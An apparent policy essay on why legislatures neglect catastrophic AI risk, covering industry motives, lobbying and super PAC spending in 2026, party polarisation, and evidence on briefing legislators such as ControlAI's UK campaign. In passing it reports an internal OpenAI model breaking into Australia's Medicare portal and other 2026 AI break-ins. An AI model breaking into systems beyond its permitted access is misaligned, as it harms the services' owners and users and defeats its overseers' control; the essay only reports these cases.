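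Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide good evidence that alarming stories don't make the public indifferent to bias or job losses, so legislators should still hear about those problems from voters. But the experiments don't show how legislators divide their time. A survey respondent can rate every danger 9 out of 10, while a committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on deepfakes. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists, constituents and party leaders for years.

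*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials of American counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause came out between the two surveys, and the statement on extinction came out during the second. Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation in the coming decades, and support for regulation rose from 2022 to 2023. Officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years and felt poorly informed about it. Members of Congress might answer differently, because local officials have more reason to think about police cameras than about superintelligence.

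There is no sign in the legislative record that catastrophic risk has pushed present harms aside. Biden's 2023 executive order, issued during intense public discussion of extinction, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers. The federal AI bills that have got furthest are mostly about familiar harms. If anything, present harms have crowded out catastrophic risk in Congress. Legislators can also deal with both, as California did in the autumn of 2025, when its governor signed a law on the most advanced models and, about two weeks later, one on companion chatbots that includes protections for children.

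### Which priorities can carry catastrophic risk

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and that these goals conflict. Policymakers are most likely to take up catastrophic risk when measures against it also serve one of these goals.

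Of these priorities, national security can most easily accommodate concern about catastrophic AI risk. Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI systems both for loss of control and for their use as weapons. An official who cares only about weapons could support that, and the government would still learn something about control. The China hearing also gave members an occasion to ask about superintelligence. But measures are much easier to add to the China agenda when they restrict China. At the same hearing, Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, announced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government. The bill would do nothing about an American company that lost control of its own system. Licensing or a pause would slow American companies directly, and the race argument remains a strong reason for officials to reject both.

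Concern about child safety also leads legislators to discuss catastrophic AI risk. Krishnamoorthi's opening statement moved from a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents to a clip from *The Matrix*, and then to his bill on AGI safety. Seth Moulton, the Massachusetts Democrat, said that Congress was only now recognizing what social media does to children, 20 years after its invention, which is also an argument against waiting to act on AI. The remedies for harm to children and catastrophic risk overlap only in part. A rule about what chatbots may say to teenagers would not have applied to the internal OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Duties to report incidents, allow outside testing and protect whistleblowers could address both problems.

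Concern about children has already helped efforts to address catastrophic risk indirectly. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses at the China hearing whether the country might lose the race without one. Six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, talked about protecting children and musicians rather than humanity, but the vote left California free to pass its law on catastrophic risk that September.

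Advocates could use concern about jobs to introduce the argument about gradual disempowerment, because both are about what happens to people when firms and governments no longer need their work. Voters seem to respond to the subject of jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of extinction had not mobilised the public, but that concern rose when messages were about employment, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and most of the other contributors work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues. A message that worries voters also may not lead to the right law, since a legislator who wants to save jobs may support retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would make an AI system easier to control.

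Of these priorities, economic growth is the hardest to reconcile with concern about catastrophic risk, though Beall and Clark both tried. Beall told the committee that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear power might have led to an accident, and that the excessive regulation that followed had cost the country access to nuclear energy. Clark warned that an AI accident without federal rules in place could lead to extreme overregulation. A legislator who accepted this argument could vote for modest rules purely to protect the industry. The argument works best for accidents small enough for an industry to survive.

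## Distrust of those giving the warnings, industry money and party lines

Many of the best-known warnings of AI catastrophe come from people who run AI companies or work for them. These people know the technology well, but a legislator who suspects a commercial motive can dismiss their warnings without considering the argument.

### What an AI company could gain from a warning

A warning about AI can work as an advertisement, because a system that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. In September 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked whether AI companies were "generating their own demand for future security products", according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

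A warning can also help a company get rules that hurt its rivals. Tests, audits and licences cost money, and a giant company can afford them more easily than a start-up. Economists call it rent-seeking when a company uses the government to gain an advantage it could not win in the market. Ted Cruz of Texas told Raw Story that he had seen "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". His opinion matters more than most because he chairs the Senate commerce committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal's bill stalled. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people often asked him to regulate them, and he took this to mean they didn't want competition.

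Companies do sometimes support regulation that holds back smaller rivals. In 2009 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported a law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Rival companies called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to catch up. But public health groups also supported the law, so a rule that helps a big company can still be worth having.

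Finally, a company might want to draw attention away from harm it is already causing. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies do this by talking about a disaster that might happen, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. According to Kayser-Bril, such talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril considers this very different from the cigarette companies' calls for more research, and traces those calls to a meeting in New York in December 1953.

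Kayser-Bril also finds the timing suspicious. The March 2023 letter asking for a pause appeared while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and none of the executives who signed it paused. One of them, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company four months later. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

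Kayser-Bril thinks the companies probably didn't plan this together but noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. That is plausible, but the story did not protect them very well. The final AI Act still covers discrimination, and it adds duties, absent from the Commission's original 2021 proposal, for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the Act, as Kayser-Bril points out, but a politician who wants to help European business can do that without any talk of extinction. The argument about losing control is also much older than the products it supposedly protects, since Good published his version in 1965.

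### Do the companies behave as the sceptics expect?

OpenAI has often opposed strict rules, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI companies gave warnings mainly to get rules that favour them. In June 2023, when Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed the California bill on catastrophic harm that Governor Newsom vetoed. This record is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI wants tight regulation, but it doesn't fit Cruz's theory that the companies want the government in charge.

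Anthropic fits the theory better because it has funded campaigns for stronger safeguards. But the FRONTIER Act and California's 2025 law put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and mostly spare start-ups. A large company might still gain if the rules made customers trust it more.

Troy Downing, a Montana Republican who founded an internet company, had a different objection. Anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, he said, "so there's something else going on there" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). The companies usually reply that if one of them stopped alone, less careful rivals would continue without it. This is a reasonable argument, but a company that simply wanted to keep making money would say the same thing, so Downing can't learn much about a company's motives from it.

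### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. How much a warning should change an official's mind can therefore depend heavily on the speaker's incentives. As an invented example, suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. A company that profits from warnings might give one with a probability of 80% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't, so its warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 6.6%. For a person who would lose a lot by speaking, the probabilities might be 40% and 5%, and the warning should raise the estimate to about 30%.

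Some people who warn about AI have little to gain or a lot to lose. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement for departing staff in 2024, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Jacob Coxon, whose warning alarmed Congress in September 2026, gave up his equity in Anthropic, but he had worked there for only four months and may have had little to lose.

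The idea that talk of extinction is a sales pitch does very little to explain the sacrifices Hinton and Kokotajlo made. Those sacrifices show that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong. AI companies employ thousands of people, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small, and journalists would write about them rather than the colleagues who stayed. Academics can also benefit from alarm, because it attracts grants and attention, and they disagree with one another about the risk.

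Legislators can also distrust a warning because it sounds extreme, whatever the speaker's motives. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender that people who made predictions like Coxon's usually undermined their own credibility, and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The member nevertheless supported a select committee on AI, because it would spare their staff from having to learn so much about the subject. The example comes from one anonymous legislator, but it suggests that someone can reject the forecast and still support a modest response.

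Earlier alarms make new ones harder to believe. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. The delay was a reasonable precaution with a new technology, but sceptics still cite it as an example of hype. People who sincerely expect a catastrophe will therefore lose some officials' attention if they say so, but if they talk only about cyberattacks, officials may never learn what worries them most.

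### Lobbying and access

Companies must report how much they spend on lobbying the US government, but not how much goes to each subject. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported more than $24 million in 2024.

Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence on the EU. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google had 10. The count doesn't show what was discussed, and some companies may have warned about extinction as well as asked for weaker rules.

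There is good evidence that money helps people get access to politicians. In an experiment published in 2016 by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its supporters. When the group described the supporters as donors, they were more than three times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a senior aide as when it described them as constituents.

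The evidence that money changes votes is much weaker. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect, or an effect opposite to what donors wanted. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so those politicians might have voted the same way without the money.

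But these studies can examine only bills that reached a vote. Money could also help keep a bill in committee, or persuade a legislator not to write it. Most federal proposals on catastrophic AI risk have stalled early, so a study of votes would miss any influence lobbyists had on them.

### The super PACs of 2026

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, most of it from two rival networks, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

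Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

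Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Public First Action, the group behind the other network, said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

The industry's side probably did not outspend its opponents in the congressional races. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites a tracker that puts spending at $27.9 million by groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million by AI safety groups and populists critical of the industry. Citation Needed's tracker puts spending by Leading the Future's network at $37.6 million, which would make the two sides nearly equal. Neither tracker covers state elections, where Meta has funded its own super PACs.

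The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of powerful AI models. In June, he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

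After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most that Leading the Future's network and an allied group that promotes data centres spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

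A super PAC's record of wins is weak evidence of its influence. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI networks, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The same caution applies to groups that support AI regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that one such group, Tomorrow Together, won all six races it spent money on. But Democrats won a landslide that night, and AI doesn't seem to have decided most people's votes, as Hashim (2026) observes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.

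The money may have had more effect on legislators who weren't in these races. Leading the Future's spending against Bores might deter them from sponsoring an AI bill, while Public First's spending to defend him might make them feel safer sponsoring one. Election results can't show either effect. Campaign money arrived too late to explain most of the neglect, because Leading the Future began only in August 2025, more than two years after the statement on extinction.

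### How AI becomes a party issue

Distrust and money do more damage when they follow party lines, because a legislator can then reject a proposal based on who supports it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this happened to AI in American states. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to nearly all state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it.

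Of the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) were concerned about social and ethical risks. The parties disagreed more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and they were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving the government more staff and expertise on AI.

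Jacobson and colleagues then examined the debates and votes on AI laws in three states.

| Law | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about the algorithms that help decide whether to release defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before an employer uses AI to assess a video interview | Support from both parties |
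| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that let AI alone choose whom to interview in person | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Tests by insurers for discrimination in their use of AI | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition by police and schools | Support from both parties |

They identify four things that can turn AI into a party issue: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. Idaho is an example of the first. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, originally wanted proof that the algorithms were free of racial bias. Opponents denied there was any bias, so he dropped this requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see how the systems worked. He also had a powerful ally in the companies that insure bail, which lose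 business when courts release defendants without it.

In Colorado, 10 insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill, 12 consumer, civil rights and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year, six academics supported the bill to limit facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a trade association and one from Clearview AI. The academics may have helped win over Republicans, but the two bills differed in too many ways to be sure. In the survey, legislators from both parties ranked academics second among the groups they would listen to on AI's social and ethical effects, which is encouraging for researchers who want to warn them.

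Only about 2% of the legislators replied to the survey, and all the evidence predates ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that passed, so they could have missed bills that party conflict killed. The four triggers have not been tested as causes and are better treated as things to look for.

### Is catastrophic risk following the same path?

Concern about catastrophic risk was already more common among Democrats before 2026. Only two of the 11 members whom Roe listed as seeing AI as a danger to humanity were Republicans. Most of the dozens of members who called for urgent action in September were Democrats. One of them, Joe Morelle of New York, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. In response to that week's warnings, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail the country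 needed was a strong and smart president.

More than a dozen lawmakers from Trump's own party still told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously (Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026)). Jay Obernolte warned of a possible "Chernobyl moment" and said he thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, according to Prior. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, doubts that Congress knows enough to regulate AI but said that the technology needs a kill switch.

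The election money doesn't divide neatly by party either. Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In one Florida race, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First spent more than $850,000 on his Republican opponent. An earlier count by Citation Needed found that Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans, but the campaign against Bores would account for nearly all of the $8 million.

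The parties seem to be dividing more over remedies than over whether there is a danger, as the state legislators did. The proposed ban on superintelligence came from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer instead proposed a bill that would have a federal agency write standards for identifying AI agents on a network, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on light measures can be a "pseudo-consensus", because one party sees them as a first step and the other hopes they will be the last. Both parties' support for tests and incident reports may therefore not extend to licences or a pause.

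Supporters of stricter rules may need allies like Idaho's bail companies, whose business interests gave Republicans a reason to regulate. Banks, hospitals and power companies could be such allies, since they would bear much of the cost if AI agents broke into their systems. But many also want to use AI, so they might support security rules and oppose anything that slowed the technology down.

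## What experiments and briefing campaigns show about persuading legislators

A good email can get legislators' attention, and in Britain a small campaign group has persuaded more than 100 of them to sign a statement that mentions human extinction. There is much less evidence that emails or briefings change how a legislature votes, particularly on a risk as unusual as this one.

### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

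Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested which kinds of message about AI get a response from legislators. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed the offices of all of the more than 7,300 American state legislators. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

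Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The email contained a story, expert information or, in the control group, background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of content had one version that stressed competition and another that stressed ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. The other was about Robert Williams, a Michigan man whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The expert information was more neutral and came with a fact sheet. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

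Schiff and Schiff counted someone as engaged if they clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story. That difference is too small to show that stories work better, but expert information had no advantage either, even on such a technical subject.

These are relative increases, and the absolute effect could be small. Neither the paper's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's article about it for the London School of Economics gives the share of the control group that engaged. If that share was 5%, stories raised engagement to 6.7%, or 17 more offices per thousand. If it was 20%, stories raised engagement to about 27%. The share was probably not much below 5%. If the groups were about equal in size, each kind of content went to roughly 2,400 offices, and an increase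 of 28% from a much lower share would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The control email was also a weak comparison, since a link to an organisation's website is less inviting than a story or a fact sheet. Comparing the ethics email with the competition email is more informative. Legislators in both parties were as likely to engage with one as with the other, so advocates don't have to present AI as a race with China to get their attention.

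Legislators engaged more in states where the legislature had more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff could not assign these conditions at random, so other differences between the states may explain the results. But if the emails drew interest partly because AI was a new topic, they would probably do worse today, now that state legislators have dealt with hundreds of AI bills over several years.

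None of the messages that Schiff and Schiff describe was about catastrophic risk, so the results may not carry over to it. Williams was a real person with a real grievance, while a story about human extinction has to be made up. The AI break-ins of 2026 do now provide true stories about smaller losses of control.

Research on other subjects also suggests caution about stories. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 messages. The personal stories seemed to help get attention. But *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, a study of messages about childcare, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for a policy. A legislator may click on an alarming story about AI and then decide that the sender isn't credible.

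### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began approaching British legislators in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain the risk, and then ask the legislator to support a public statement. About three of them worked on briefing British politicians.

Signatories to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They add that specialised AI can help science and medicine but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They call on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

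When ControlAI first showed the statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By February 2026, ControlAI had given more than 140 briefings.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, gives a more detailed count for 5 May 2026. By then 125 legislators had signed, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 7% of MPs had therefore signed. The group's website still puts the British total at over 125, along with more than 30 legislators in Canada (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*).

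The prediction that nobody would sign was wrong. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had a similar worry about the phrase "global catastrophic risk", so people who advise politicians may often make this mistake.

Still, the statement is easier to sign than it first appears. A signatory only reports what scientists and executives have said about extinction, and can do so honestly while thinking extinction very unlikely. Signing doesn't mean supporting a ban, and Labour MPs who sign are supporting their own party's policy, since Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models.

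Some supporters have gone much further, including Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who signed the statement. In a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, he argued that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition, and that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that "could extinguish humanity".

### What the signatures can't show

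Of the politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support it, about 48.5% went on to sign, according to lgonza. This figure excludes those who signed without a meeting. It is impressive for an unfamiliar cause, but it doesn't show how many signed because of the briefing.

Legislators who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore the invitation. Some might have signed after reading just a one-page letter. If a third of them would have, the briefings increased the share who signed by about 15 percentage points rather than 48.5. News about AI was also becoming more alarming during the campaign, so some legislators may already have been ready to sign when ControlAI reached them.

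Separating these explanations would require a comparison group of similar legislators whom ControlAI had not approached. But according to its report on 2025, ControlAI contacted every lawmaker in the UK. That was sensible for a campaign seeking as many supporters as possible, but it left no comparison group.

lgonza instead compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained about 87, and Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, about 45. The People's Pledge had well-connected founders and a cause that was already popular, so ControlAI's speed is notable. But the campaigns asked for different things, and the comparison can't show what ControlAI's supporters would have done without a briefing. lgonza and the post's co-writer also belong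 to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer found a better way to test briefings, which he describes in an interview published by the Niskanen Center as *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. While working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly picked four of them for each legislator. He could then compare support for a bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he had briefed on other bills. Everyone had agreed to a meeting, so willingness to meet could not explain the difference.

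ControlAI could run a similar experiment after the next election by randomly choosing which new MPs to approach first. After six months, it could compare the signatures, speeches and parliamentary questions of those MPs with those of the MPs it had not yet approached. Some MPs would talk to each other about the briefings, which would make the effect look smaller than it was, but the result would still be much more informative than a conversion rate.

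The campaign's figures allow a rough comparison of briefings with emails from constituents. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with roughly two briefing meetings per signature. But the emails required few resources from the group, and some may have made politicians more willing to meet.

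### The dispute over naming extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who would rather talk about jobs and children, based their advice partly on an October 2025 survey of Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

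Messages about jobs performed best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an AI takeover to their own lives.

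The method shows only which messages people preferred, not how persuasive any of the 18 was. It also relies on what people said might make them act, and saying this is much easier than acting. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about jobs may therefore be better at winning agreement than at getting people to contact their legislators.

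Soares takes the opposite view in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, and Yudkowsky agrees with him. His most practical argument is that different dangers need different remedies. A government that responds to a warning about deepfakes will pass a law on deepfakes, which won't stop a company from building a superintelligence. He also thinks there may not be enough time to lead politicians gradually from familiar problems to extinction, the one that worries him most.

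Soares also argues that people notice when someone uses a secondary issue to hide their real concern, and then trust that person less. He says directness works better with politicians in practice. At one dinner, people worried about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was much more afraid of a self-improving AI that might wipe out humanity and could exist within three years.

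The story shows that at least one official was ahead of the people trying to persuade him, but not how common this is. Officials who agree to have dinner with Soares are likely to be unusually open to his message, and those who find it absurd may be too polite to say so. Soares and Yudkowsky write that they don't claim expertise in politics. ControlAI used the word "extinction" and still got signatures, which partly supports them, but nobody knows whether a statement about jobs or children would have got more.

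The two sides also address different audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise voters, who may give a message a few seconds, while Soares is mostly describing conversations with officials, who can ask questions for half an hour. A campaigner could reasonably talk to voters about jobs and to legislators about extinction, provided they would be comfortable with each audience hearing what they told the other. Soares's complaint about dishonesty applies to people who hide what they believe, not to those who worry about both. The experiments on distraction also give little reason to think that worrying about one issue makes people worry less about the other.

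Schiff and Schiff's design could help settle which arguments about AI persuade legislators. Researchers could randomly assign each legislator an email about extinction, loss of control at a named company, or lost jobs, all with an invitation to the same briefing. They could then record who came and who later supported a bill on catastrophic risk.

### Whether public discussion moves Congress

Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy depends on legislators responding when the public becomes concerned. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this response in Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019. The data were 4.9 million messages about AI from the public, 1,477 from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

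Schiff tracked how often each group discussed AI and how often it used three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. He then modeled statistically how these amounts changed over time. Essentially, this means predicting how much Congress will discuss AI from how much it has discussed it recently, and checking whether adding the public's recent messages improves the prediction. If it does, the public's attention tends to change before Congress's.

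More public discussion of AI in general predicted more attention from Congress, and no other relationship between the public, the press and Congress was as strong. This is somewhat surprising, because an earlier study of 100 policy topics had found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. But when Schiff analyzed each frame separately, the public seemed to lead Congress only on innovation. More public discussion of AI's ethical problems did not predict more attention from Congress.

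| Frame | Share of the public's messages | Share of Congress's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% |

These shares, calculated from Schiff's counts, suggest that Congress was not ignoring ethics. Its members raised it far more often, as a share of their total, than the public did. They may have been responding to researchers and campaign groups, or to scandals that the public mostly discussed in other terms.

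Schiff warns that the method gives only limited evidence of cause and effect. If a company announces a new product, Twitter users may react within hours and a congressional office may follow a few days later, without either influencing the other. Twitter users also aren't typical voters, and the members of Congress together posted fewer than ten messages about AI per week. The study did not treat catastrophic risk as a separate frame, and it ended before ChatGPT was released. It offers some support for thinking that public interest in AI makes Congress pay attention, but it gives campaigners reason to doubt that Congress will then take up the problem that worried the public.

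### From a click to a vote

An advocate who wants a law needs more than legislators' attention. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments that political scientists ran with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about bills already under consideration. The researchers then checked whether those legislators were more likely to co-sponsor the bills or support them on social media.

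The researchers found no evidence that the lobbyists' information influenced legislators' positions, but the same kind of information did when a legislative staffer provided it. They concluded that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. That fits the suspicion many members of Congress have expressed about warnings from AI companies, and legislators might be similarly cautious about campaign groups.

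ControlAI's briefings could do better than those lobbyists' did, because many legislators had never heard of the risk and so had more to learn, and because the group had no product to sell. But legislators who sign a statement take on no particular duty, while those who co-sponsor a bill have to defend its details.

Telling legislators what their constituents think can change how they vote. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexicans about their governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. Advocates of AI safety rules could try sending legislators local poll results too, since around 60% of people in existing polls are concerned about losing control of AI. They would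 not need to mobilise those people first. But legislators may also see that voters care more about prices, and local polls would work against the advocates wherever voters opposed the rules.

The evidence looks very different depending on the outcome.

| Outcome | Main result | Random comparison group? | About catastrophic AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or webinar registration | 28% to 34% more engagement than with the control email (Schiff and Schiff) | Yes | No |
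| Message from a member of Congress | Public attention to AI tended to come first (Schiff) | No | Not separately |
| Signature | 125 British legislators by May 2026 (ControlAI) | No | Yes |
| Speech or proposed law | Debates, an amendment and a bill in Britain (ControlAI) | No | Yes |
| Co-sponsorship or public support | No clear effect from lobbyists, some from a staffer (*Limits of Lobbying*) | Yes | No |
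| Vote | Local polls changed votes (Butler and Nickerson) | Yes | No |

The British campaign has produced the most activity beyond signatures. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the backing of 11 MPs from three parties. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale loss of life.

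In September Sobel introduced a bill, also drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter made a much stronger request than the original statement, so at least some legislators were willing to go beyond general concern. But it had only a little over half as many signatories as the statement, and some who signed the letter may not have signed the statement.

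The government declined to support the bill. Sobel had introduced it as a backbencher, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. On the day of the letter, one of its signatories, Zac Goldsmith, asked ministers in the Lords what they were discussing with other governments about regulating superintelligence. Lord Wood answered for the Foreign Office 17 days later, in a reply recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged "serious risks" from AI and described Britain's work with other countries on testing and sharing information, but did not mention superintelligence or a treaty.

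Part of the difficulty may be that ControlAI has mostly briefed people who don't run the government. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the number of meetings doesn't show who changed whose mind. But in Britain ministers control most of Parliament's time and usually command a majority, so a campaign can win over many backbenchers and still not get a vote. The American experiments suggest a friendlier route, in which officials at the AI Security Institute, whom ministers already employ, would make the case.

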